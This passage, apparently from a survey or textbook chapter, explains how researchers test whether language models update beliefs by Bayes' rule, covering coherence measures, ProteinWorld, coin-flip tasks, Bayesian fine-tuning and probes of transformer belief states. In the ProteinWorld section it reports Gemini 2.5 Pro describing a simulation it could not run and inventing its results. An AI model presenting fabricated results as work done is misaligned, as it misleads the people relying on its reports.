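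Even the best coefficients leave a lot unexplained. For the larger Llama model, the expected updates account for 55% of the variance in the observed ones (0.739 squared), so an auditor who used its likelihoods to predict a single update could easily be far off. The update went in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons. Some of these cases matter little, because the expected update is close to zero when a remark favours neither author, and a small error can then reverse the direction.

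The coefficient also depends on how the model treats sentence order. Imran and colleagues measured the prior and likelihoods in texts that name the author before the remark, and the posterior in texts that put the remark first. The observed and expected updates are equal only if swapping the two sentences leaves the relative probabilities of the authors unchanged. But someone who has just named Jane Austen may go on to say what is special about her, while someone who begins by stating a general taste may go on to name a less obvious author. Even if a model predicted such writers perfectly, its observed and expected updates would differ, and its coefficient would be below 1 if the difference varied irregularly from remark to remark. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect how people write rather than an error in updating.

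### What the gradient adds

A correlation cannot detect uniform under-updating. If a system's observed update is always 0.457 times the expected one, the points still lie on a straight line and the coefficient is exactly 1. A correlation also cannot detect a constant shift. Suppose a system makes the correct update on each document, then multiplies its odds of lead by an extra factor of 4 regardless of the content. Its coefficient is also 1, although it would become almost certain of lead after reading a few irrelevant documents.

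Imran and colleagues therefore also report the gradient, the slope of the best-fit line of observed updates against expected ones. Exact conditionalisation gives a gradient of 1. Every model they tested had a gradient below 1, and the gradients in the table range from 0.295 to 0.482.

The larger Llama model's gradient is 0.457, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies its odds by only 4^0.457, or about 1.9. On average, this moves a credence of 50% to about 65%, when the model's own likelihoods imply 80%. Two independent pieces of evidence of this strength would move it to 78% instead of 94%. An auditor also has to check where the fitted line crosses zero to detect a constant shift, since a system's credence should not move when the expected update is zero.

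Imran and colleagues do not know why all the models under-updated, but they found that the gradient was lower for remarks that were improbable whichever author the text named. On Noor and Yang's account, distrust would produce this pattern.

The remarks differed in other ways too, so distrust is only one possible explanation. Some remarks about novelists are two words long, and others are more than 30. If naming Austen instead of Shakespeare makes each of 30 tokens 5% more likely, the likelihood ratio for the whole remark is 4.3. Such slight cues, many of them stylistic, may have little effect on which author the model names afterwards. Random error in the measured likelihood ratios would also lower the gradient.

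### How the choice of measure reversed the trend

An earlier version of the study came to the opposite conclusion about size. There, Imran and colleagues used the Bayesian Coherence Error, the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates, and reported that larger and more capable models were less coherent. They suggested several explanations, including the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", and the possibility that token probabilities might not be a valid measure of belief.

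The later version identifies a flaw in the error measure. If a model gives every token the same probability whatever the text, its expected and observed updates are all zero, so it gets a perfect score even though it has learned nothing. A model can also get a worse score just because its likelihoods are more definite. Suppose a small model's log odds should change by 1, given its likelihoods, but change by 0.5, while a larger model's should change by 2 but change by 1.2. The larger model makes more of the required change (60% against 50%) but has a higher squared error (0.64 against 0.25).

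Dividing by the variance of the expected updates removes this penalty. If the gradient g is an ordinary least-squares slope and r is the coefficient, the published figures are enough for the calculation:

variance of (expected − observed) / variance of expected = 1 − 2g + g² / r²

A perfect conditionaliser scores 0 on this scale and a system that never updates scores 1. The score falls as models get larger in all five families, for example from 0.57 to 0.47 for Llama 3 and from 0.84 to 0.65 for GPT-2. The corrected error measure therefore supports the later conclusion that larger models are more coherent, though even the best model in the table, the larger Qwen, scores 0.46.

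Forecasting questions gave a less encouraging result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for several kinds of consistency. For any two events A and B, Bayes' rule requires:

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the other checks, but not on the one for Bayes' rule, which was the most complex. Both models produced many strong violations (above 0.2 on the study's scale). Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times to measure the effect of randomness, which accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

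Imran and colleagues suspect that an error-based measure again penalised the more confident model. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to all four questions satisfies the equation exactly (0.25 = 0.25), while one who gives more definite answers has more room for error. Imran and colleagues doubt that the reversal curse was responsible, because it should have affected their own results too. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, and the studies differ in more than the measure. Imran and colleagues compared many pre-trained models on short remarks, while Fluri and colleagues compared the forecasts of two chat models, which are too few to establish a trend with size.

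### The information processing gap

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) used another measure, the information processing gap, in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. The idea comes from a 1988 paper by the econometrician Arnold Zellner, who described updating as a process that takes in the prior and the likelihood and produces the new credences and the overall probability of the evidence. Zellner measured the information in each as a logarithm, averaged over the new credences, and found that the rule that neither adds nor loses information is Bayes' rule.

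If q(H) is the system's new credence in H, and P(H | E) is the reference posterior from its own prior and likelihoods, the difference between output and input simplifies to:

gap = sum over H of q(H) × log₂(q(H) / P(H | E))

This is the KL divergence between the system's posterior and the reference posterior, here in bits. Suppose a system has a prior of 0.2 for lead and the correct likelihoods for the strip, so that its reference posterior after a red strip is 0.5:

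| Credence after a red strip | Gap in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (no update) | 0.278 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 1 |

The gap is the same for a system that ignores the strip as for one that moves to 0.8, because it measures the size of a departure from Bayes' rule but not its direction. An auditor who wants to know whether a system under-updates also needs the gradient or the credences.

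A small gap also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026), which re-examines Zellner's argument, explains that losing information in his sense means being incoherent with the prior and likelihood, and has nothing to do with how close the posterior is to the truth. The paper adds that Bayes' rule is the only solution because of how Zellner chose to measure information, not because of anything intrinsic to information processing.

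### When heuristic updates do better

Chen and colleagues tested several ways for a language model to take evidence into account. Some produced updates that were Bayesian or nearly so, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian computation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic models of the world are misspecified.

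Breaking Bayes' rule can improve an answer, as in the well example. Suppose a system has the right prior of 0.2 but assigns a 96% chance of a red strip to wells with lead and 6% to wells without. Its likelihood ratio is then 16, when the true ratio is 4. After a red strip, exact conditionalisation raises its probability of lead to 0.8. A heuristic that halves every change in log odds would multiply the odds by 4, the square root of 16, giving the correct probability of 0.5. The heuristic has a gap of 0.32 bits but an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with no gap and an error of 0.34 for exact conditionalisation.

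The under-updating that Imran and colleagues observed could be a correction of this kind. Their test cannot show whether it is, because it has no true probabilities to compare the models' probabilities with.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the elicited likelihoods are at fault. Asking a model how often strips turn red in wells with lead may be a poor way to find out what it relies on when it sees a red strip. Its training may have included many cases of people reasoning from a test result to a conclusion, but few statements of how often each result occurs. The model could then have good information about strips that the question about likelihoods does not bring out. In that case, the system's update might prove close to Bayesian if the auditor could check it against the likelihoods the system actually uses.

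On both readings, a system can follow Bayes' rule and still give poor answers. An engineer might build a diagnostic tool that asks a language model for a prior and likelihoods, then applies Bayes' rule in ordinary code. The tool's gap would be zero by design, but its answers could be worse than the model's direct answers. Chen and colleagues propose using the gap to diagnose problems in systems built around language models. If the gap is small but the predictions are poor, the engineer should look for the fault in the prior or the likelihoods. If the gap is large but the predictions are good, forcing the system to follow Bayes' rule would probably make it worse until someone corrects the likelihoods.

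Good scores on other measures can also hide a model's incoherence. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal and colleagues (2025) found incoherence even in strong models that were accurate or well calibrated on the same tasks. Filbry and colleagues, who also tested updating in a game of twenty questions, found that models from various families and release years were often internally inconsistent when they did not reason before answering.

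An auditor can predict a system that always halves its log odds updates, but a heuristic that depends on the topic or the wording of the evidence would be much harder to predict, even if it performed well.

### Likelihoods of zero

An auditor learns very little from a self-consistency test if the system's likelihoods are too extreme. Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran into this problem in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, when they repeated with language models a set of studies first done on people. In the original studies, published in 2019, Cao and colleagues found that people used the proportions of men and women in a profession in their own estimates but condemned someone else for doing the same.

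Vitali and Banaji gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same tasks. In one, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor. After being told that one of the two had performed surgery, it estimated that probability again. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji collected 420 responses from each model and compared them with responses from 294 people.

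They conclude that both models came close to Bayesian reasoning, as people had. But in 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the reference posterior 100%, whatever the prior. GPT-4o's median prior that the man was the doctor was 0.73 and Claude's was about 0.67, but the reference posterior would have been the same with a prior of 0.01. The test therefore can't show whether the models took their priors into account. People generally allowed that some nurses perform surgery, so their answers did test how they combined priors and likelihoods.

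The order of the questions also mattered, because each model answered all of them in a single conversation. When Claude gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%, but when it gave them last, its median posterior was 95%. Claude put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%, so by its own likelihoods any posterior below 100% is a mistake, with an infinite information processing gap. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because moving from a prior of 0.67 to a posterior of 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of about 9. If 90% of doctors performed surgery, about 10% of nurses would have to as well, so the 0% Claude stated afterwards doesn't describe the update it had just made. The order also strongly affected GPT-4o's posteriors, but it had less effect on people's.

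A second study, with 840 responses from each model, tested for hypocrisy. The models first did a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had talked to air traffic control. Again, almost all the likelihood ratios were infinite (99.0% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude). After some unrelated questions, the models were told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, with 4 as the neutral point. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 on all four scales and Claude's were 1.

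Vitali and Banaji interpret this as a stronger form of the hypocrisy that people showed. The ceiling effect makes this doubtful. In the hospital task, both models gave likelihoods that imply no nurse performs surgery. A man and a woman who have both performed surgery are then equally certain to be doctors, so Person X is wrong to call the man more likely to be one. The models' rating of that statement as inaccurate was therefore consistent with their own likelihoods. People's likelihoods support Person X more, because they allow for some nurses performing surgery, in which case sex ratios still matter.

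This objection does not explain why Claude always gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness. In a pilot study, both models also condemned similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. The evidence there was weaker, since people who aren't butchers sometimes carve a pig, so the models may not have treated it as conclusive. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the model for its likelihoods in the scenario it is judging. Using evidence that is common under both hypotheses, such as having worked a night shift, would also let the prior affect the answer.

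## Testing updates against a posterior known from outside

An auditor who checks a system against its own likelihoods cannot find out whether those likelihoods are right. The auditor can address this by simulating the world that produces the evidence. A program could generate wells, put lead in 20% of them, and turn test strips red with probability 0.8 where there is lead and 0.2 where there isn't. The right credence in lead after a red strip is then 0.5, whatever likelihoods the system assigns, and the auditor only has to read one credence from the system instead of four.

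The auditor still has to decide how much to tell the system about this world. If the prompt states all three figures, a wrong answer means that the system combined them badly or did not accept them. If the system has to learn the figures from examples, it can update perfectly from wrong assumptions and still give an answer that differs from the reference posterior. Researchers have built both kinds of test, and some models do far better when the prompt states the figures.

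### Measuring the distance from the reference

Filbry and colleagues measured errors with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The information processing gap is the same measure with the system's credences in first place, but Filbry and colleagues put the reference posterior P first and the system's credences Q second:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over H of P(H) × log₂(P(H) / Q(H))

Suppose the reference is 0.5 for lead and 0.5 for no lead, and the system gives 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

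The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If a system becomes certain of lead when the reference probability is 0.5, its information processing gap is 1 bit. With the reference first, its divergence is infinite, because it has ruled out something that may well be true. Filbry and colleagues put the reference first because wrongly discarding a hypothesis is arguably a worse mistake in science than keeping a refuted one too long. To keep the numbers finite, they raised every credence below one in a million to that value, which gives the overconfident system a divergence of about 9 bits. This is large enough that a few credences set to zero too early can dominate an average.

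### Calculating with stated numbers

For their main test, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of imaginary worlds that could not have been in any model's training data. Each world has eight classes of protein with invented names, and every protein has eight numerical attributes. In the simple version, each attribute follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the class, and each of six experiments reveals one attribute exactly. The prompt includes the prior and all the means and variances. After each result, the model outputs a credence for every class, and those credences determine which experiment comes next. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and used each class once per world as the true answer, which gave 40 runs of six experiments each.

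They illustrate the task with a smaller world of four proteins, in which an experiment gives a reading of −1.47 and the prior is uniform. These are the credences of the open model Gemma-4-31B, with and without its reasoning mode, in which it writes out working before it answers:

| Protein | Mean | Variance | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
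| Thalassogen | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Nebulase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Cryovitin | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein and correctly dismissed two others. But the reading favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by a likelihood ratio of about 29, and the model's odds moved only from 1 to 1.8, about 17% of the correct change in log odds.

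Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning: Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B and two sizes of Gemma 4. All five diverged widely from the reference after a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little credence, while the older ones did little better than guessing. By the end, each model's credence in the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

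With reasoning on, the three newer models had a divergence close to zero, regardless of how many experiments they had been given. Gemma-4-31B also matched the Bayesian program at finding the protein. In the example above, it listed the hypotheses, calculated the density of the reading under each one, multiplied by the prior and rescaled. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut short when a model reached its limit on reasoning length. Models also used thousands of tokens rechecking posteriors that were already correct.

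### When the likelihood has no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another through squares and other curved functions, and experiments give noisy readings of several attributes at once. No formula gives the likelihood, so even the reference is an estimate, from 30,000 simulated proteins per class. Filbry and colleagues ran this version on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without the ability to run Python code. They show its answers for one case after two experiments:

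| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.27 |

With reasoning only, the model set the problem up correctly, recognised that it had no exact solution and named random simulation as the remedy. It could not run a simulation, but it described one anyway and made up the results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it reasoned about averages and assigned zero credence to two proteins that together deserve 0.42. This second answer, unlike the first, ranks the most likely protein first, but its divergence is about 7 bits, compared with 1.5 for the first, almost entirely because of the two zeros. If the model updated by conditionalisation, no later experiment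 could raise those credences above zero.

With code, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct simulation, and its divergence across the 40 runs fell close to zero. Not every model invented results. On the same problem, Gemma-4-31B recognised that it could not run code and approximated by hand.

### Twenty questions

Filbry and colleagues also tested updating in a task that doesn't supply the numbers. In their version of twenty questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, it gives the probability that each animal on a running list fits all the answers so far, and the researchers scale these probabilities to sum to 1. They ran one game for each of 40 animals.

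This part of the study tests self-consistency, because the reference posterior comes from the model's own likelihoods. In separate conversations, the model gives the probability of each answer for each animal, such as the probability that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for a sea otter. Multiplying a uniform prior by these probabilities across the questions gives the reference posterior.

The models were again inconsistent without reasoning, and the weaker ones almost never found the animal. Reasoning improved all three newer models substantially, but only Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent, and only for up to ten questions.

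The reference may cause part of the remaining divergence, because it treats a model's uncertainty about different questions as independent. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a uakari (a South American monkey) being a mammal, it should assign about 0.7 to "yes" for both "Is it a mammal?" and "Does it have fur?". The reference multiplies these to get 0.49, but both answers depend on the same fact, so the probability that both are "yes" is about 0.7.

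*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* takes a simpler approach to the same game, tracking the log-probability that a model assigns to the true answer as the game goes on. Qwen3 models struggled to update even when the researchers controlled for question quality, but fine-tuning helped. This method needs no likelihoods, but it rewards any increase in the model's credence in the true answer, even one larger than the evidence justifies.

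### Learning the odds from coin flips

A different test is whether a model can learn an unknown probability from examples. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read the token probabilities of small open models for the next toss of a coin. Every model favoured heads before it had seen any tosses. Models without instruction training mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80% even when told how often the coin lands heads. Three example tosses noticeably improved the predictions, but even after 100 they did not fully match the coin's probability of heads.

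To examine the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues used a sequence of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway. A Bayesian who believes that the coin never changes can keep one running count of heads and one of tails, each starting from a value that represents the prior, and predict heads in proportion to its count. Gupta and colleagues added a discount, γ, which shrinks both counts before each new toss:

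heads count → γ × heads count + 1 (if the toss is heads)

tails count → γ × tails count + 1 (if the toss is tails)

The count for the side that did not come up shrinks without gaining 1. When γ is 1, the update is ordinary conditionalisation. The best-fitting values of γ for the eight models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

These are large departures for a coin whose bias never changes. After many tosses, the discounted counts of heads and tails add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so Mistral-7B-Instruct behaves as if it had seen only about 11 tosses, and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct as if it had seen between one and two. If each gives heads a probability of 0.5, one more head takes Mistral to 0.54 and Gemma to 0.85, whereas a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 25 heads and 25 tails moves to 0.51. A martingale test would not detect the discount, because the prediction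 eventually moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each result, but shuffling the tosses would.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most deviations come from poor priors rather than faulty updates. The discounts make that hard to accept as a general claim, but they don't refute it, because the coin in this experiment did change, and a Bayesian who suspects a coin may change also gives old tosses less weight. Fitting γ on a coin that stays the same, and telling the models that it does, would help show whether the discounting comes from faulty updates or from an expectation that the coin may change.

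In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on sequences of 100 tosses of coins with a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' estimates frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. A bad prior could explain such errors early in a sequence but not late, since 100 tosses outweigh almost any prior.

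The prompt's wording may explain some of the overshoot. It told models to predict the next flip as heads or tails. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time would answer "heads" every time, so a model trained to give the best answer could put nearly all its probability on "heads" without being nearly certain that the coin will land heads. Smaller models also sometimes gave visibly different predictions when the same tosses came one per turn instead of all in one prompt.

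### From the hidden state to the prediction

For a second BayesBench task, Samanta and colleagues fitted four types of film viewer to real ratings and replaced the film titles with anonymous labels. The model is given a description of each type, then 50 ratings from one new user whose type is hidden. It reports its credence that the user belongs to each type and must use that inference to predict how the user will rate another film.

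The measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two outcomes, it is just the difference between the two probabilities for either one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average distances from the Bayesian reference were:

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
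| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models' estimates of the user's type were closer to the reference, but their rating predictions were generally further from it. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring hidden structure and using it.

The right-hand column exaggerates that gap if larger models put all their probability on one rating. The reference uses the full spread of ratings that each type gives a film, whereas the models saw only averages. If a type gives a film 3, 4 and 5 stars with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a model that identifies the type and predicts 4 stars with certainty is at a distance of 60 from the reference. A model that has no information and gives each rating from 1 to 5 stars equal probability is at a distance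 of only 40. Samanta and colleagues have other evidence for the gap, though. Telling a model which type it had given the highest probability reduced the error in its average predicted rating only modestly and unevenly.

The pattern recurred in a medical task, where simulated patients exaggerated their symptoms, played them down, reported them accurately or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave a probability of about 0.8 to the patient's true style, but their errors in judging urgency stayed roughly the same. Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, models rated between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. This task has no exact posterior, so the comparison is with dataset labels. In a fourth task, about who was at fault in a social conflict, models judged the person telling the story more leniently when talking with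 that person than when reading the same facts.

### Evidence from other people's choices

In poker, a player's bets are evidence about their cards. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compares 1,084 credences from Llama-3.1-70B in a two-player game with two references, one based only on the cards and one that also conditions on the opponent's actions. The model's credences were slightly closer to the cards-only reference. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, where the reference gave 66%.

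The size of the model's updates was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. The correlation was about 0.06, so the correct updates account for less than 1% of the variance in the model's updates. The model's updates were also three to six times too large. An auditor could correct for a constant exaggeration, but not for updates so weakly related to the evidence. However, the second reference depends on how likely the opponent is to make each bet with each hand, so a model that expected a different style of play would not match it even if it conditionalised perfectly.

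In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by making the person completely predictable. Their simulated traveller has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the traveller sees three flights and always takes the one that best fits those preferences. An assistant has to recommend a flight before seeing the choice.

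The reference, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal credence in each of 624 possible travellers. Each choice has a likelihood of 1 for travellers who would have made it and 0 for the rest. If the observed choice is the direct flight at $750, and 208 of the 624 would have picked it, each of those 208 then has a credence of 1/208.

After every round, Qiu and colleagues scored each assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing gets 33% right. The Bayesian Assistant improved from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters stayed at 37%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters from 45% to 58%. Human participants, who advised a subset of the travellers, went from 39% to 47%. Prompts to reason step by step helped little, but none of these models had the kind of built-in reasoning mode that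 helped so much in ProteinWorld.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on records of these conversations in two ways. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the record always recommends the flight that the traveller goes on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it makes the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation, which is often wrong in early rounds. Accuracy after the first and fifth rounds was:

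| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The models learned more from training on the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses than from training on the right answers, probably because a model cannot work out the right answer from the conversation so far. In the first round, for example, it has no evidence of whether the traveller cares about price, so training on the correct flight rewards a lucky guess. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses always follow from the evidence in the conversation.

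The Bayes-taught models made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to variants of the flight task, to hotel recommendations and to a web shopping task with real products. The transfer to web shopping is useful because a full Bayesian model of that task would be hard to write. Without one, though, better recommendations can't establish how closely the trained models follow Bayes' rule when shopping. All these tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, so they don't show whether the training would help a model weigh a laboratory result or a news report.

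Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested the trained models further in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Bayes-taught Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases and the oracle-taught one in 69%. Shuffling the evidence or replacing one of the traveller's choices with a random one made no significant difference to either model. When the Bayes-taught model disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The oracle-taught model spread its probability more evenly, giving them 48% and 26%.

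Comparing recommendations is still a coarse test, because different credences can lead to the same choice. Two assistants with credences of 0.55 and 0.95 that a traveller cares most about price might both recommend the cheapest flight. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also looked in the models' internal activations for the beliefs behind the recommendations.

### What a pass shows

A near-zero divergence on the simple version of ProteinWorld shows that a model can recognise a problem in Bayesian inference, recall the formula and do the arithmetic. A short program could do the same arithmetic with the numbers in the prompt, but that wouldn't show that it revises its beliefs about the world by Bayes' rule. The model might handle a doctor's letter or a witness statement differently, because these don't come with a prior and a list of likelihoods.

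The results give some reason to expect a difference. The reasoning models that were almost exact when given the numbers were less consistent in the game of twenty questions, where they had to supply the likelihoods themselves. A model that calculates perfectly may also start from a different prior in each conversation, as Filbry and colleagues' Dutch-book test suggested.

The reference posterior becomes less certain as the evidence becomes more like ordinary text. An auditor can compute an exact posterior when the evidence is given as means and variances. The same is true of film ratings, but only if the model knows as much as the reference does. For a patient's description of chest pain, the auditor has a label but no posterior. One partial solution is to present the same evidence in both forms. An auditor could first state that strips turn red for 80% of wells with lead and 20% of wells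 without, then give a fresh copy of the model a collection of inspection reports in which strips behave at those rates, without stating any percentages. If the model reaches 0.5 from the stated percentages and 0.8 from the reports, its arithmetic is sound and the error is in what it took from the reports or how it used them.

A pass also applies only to the set-up that was tested. Gemma-4-31B has the same weights with and without reasoning, but an auditor should treat the two as different update rules. The same goes for Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code. If a product runs with reasoning off, a test with reasoning on provides very little evidence about how that product updates.

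Explicit calculation is easier to audit, even if it isn't how the model normally updates. The program that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the protein problem lists the parameters, draws a million samples per protein and fixes the random seed. Anyone with the program can check its assumptions, rerun it and get the same posterior. If a system has to make its important updates this way and then act on the result, the auditor can inspect the calculation instead of inferring an update rule from inputs and outputs. The auditor would still need to check where the numbers came from and whether the system's later decisions follow the program's posterior.

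## Reading belief updates inside the network

An auditor can trace a written program's output back to its inputs, but most language model answers come without a program. To find out how a network reached such an answer, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input.

Behaviour alone cannot settle this question, because a system can give the right posterior without computing it, as the device did when it looked up the well owner's answer in a two-line table. To tell a network that computes posteriors from one that imitates them, it would help to show that the activations contain the posterior, that some operation in the network produces it from the evidence, and that the output depends on it.

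### A process with a known belief state

Much of this research uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer cannot see and emits a visible symbol at each step. The next state depends only on the current one. Models in the Mess3 family have three states and emit the symbols A, B and C. In one version, the model stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's symbol (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2.

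The belief state is the posterior over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. Each new symbol updates it as follows:

new credence in j = P(symbol | j) × (sum over i of P(i → j) × old credence in i) / P(symbol)

An observer who starts with equal credences and sees an A gives the three states 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If a B comes next, the update is:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
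| Belief after A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After allowing for a move | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Belief after B | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The products sum to 0.304, the probability of B, and dividing each product by this sum gives the last row. If B had come before A, the credences in states 1 and 2 would have been swapped. The order of A and B is informative here, so a conditionaliser's answers should depend on it.

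### Finding the belief state in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of a Mess3 process with more persistent states. The network never saw the hidden states. The researchers ran every possible input sequence through it, recorded the 64 activations at each position in the last layer, and calculated the exact belief state for each input. They then used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c such that:

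belief state ≈ W × activations + c

A function like this, trained to read a quantity from activations, is called a probe. Each belief state consists of three credences that sum to 1, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and the probe's readings closely reproduced it. The fit held when Shai and colleagues trained the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states between inputs, the probe sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

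In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief state, so any network that predicts well must contain this information in some form. The experiment showed that a linear function can read it. Shai and colleagues also tested a harder process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. Some of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The network therefore kept information it did not need for its next prediction. However, a linear function could read the belief states only from the activations of all layers together.

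Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. They cite a transformer, with weights chosen by hand, that predicts the same process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. So if a linear probe fails, the network may still represent the belief in another form.

### How attention constrains the update

The exact update is sequential because each belief state depends on the one before it. A transformer instead processes all positions in parallel and passes information between them by attention. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted sum of contributions from that position and all earlier ones, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

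Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief state a network could build in this way. Each symbol contributes a separate correction, as if it were the only symbol the observer had seen:

constrained belief = P(state) + sum over symbols of [P(state | that symbol alone) − P(state)]

In the worked example, the credence in state 2 starts at 0.333. The B adds 0.267, because B alone would raise the credence to 0.6. The A, one step earlier, subtracts 0.073, because A alone would leave it at 0.26 by now. The resulting constrained belief is 0.527, close to the exact value of 0.513. For states 1 and 3, the constrained beliefs are 0.347 and 0.127, and the exact values are 0.316 and 0.171.

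The approximation gets worse when symbols repeat. After a long run of As, the constrained belief in state 1 approaches 0.93, while the exact posterior levels off at 0.82. Each A adds its full correction even though earlier As have already made state 1 likely.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on different versions of Mess3 and found that the activations after attention closely followed the constrained beliefs. A feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately, then transformed them into approximations of the exact belief states.

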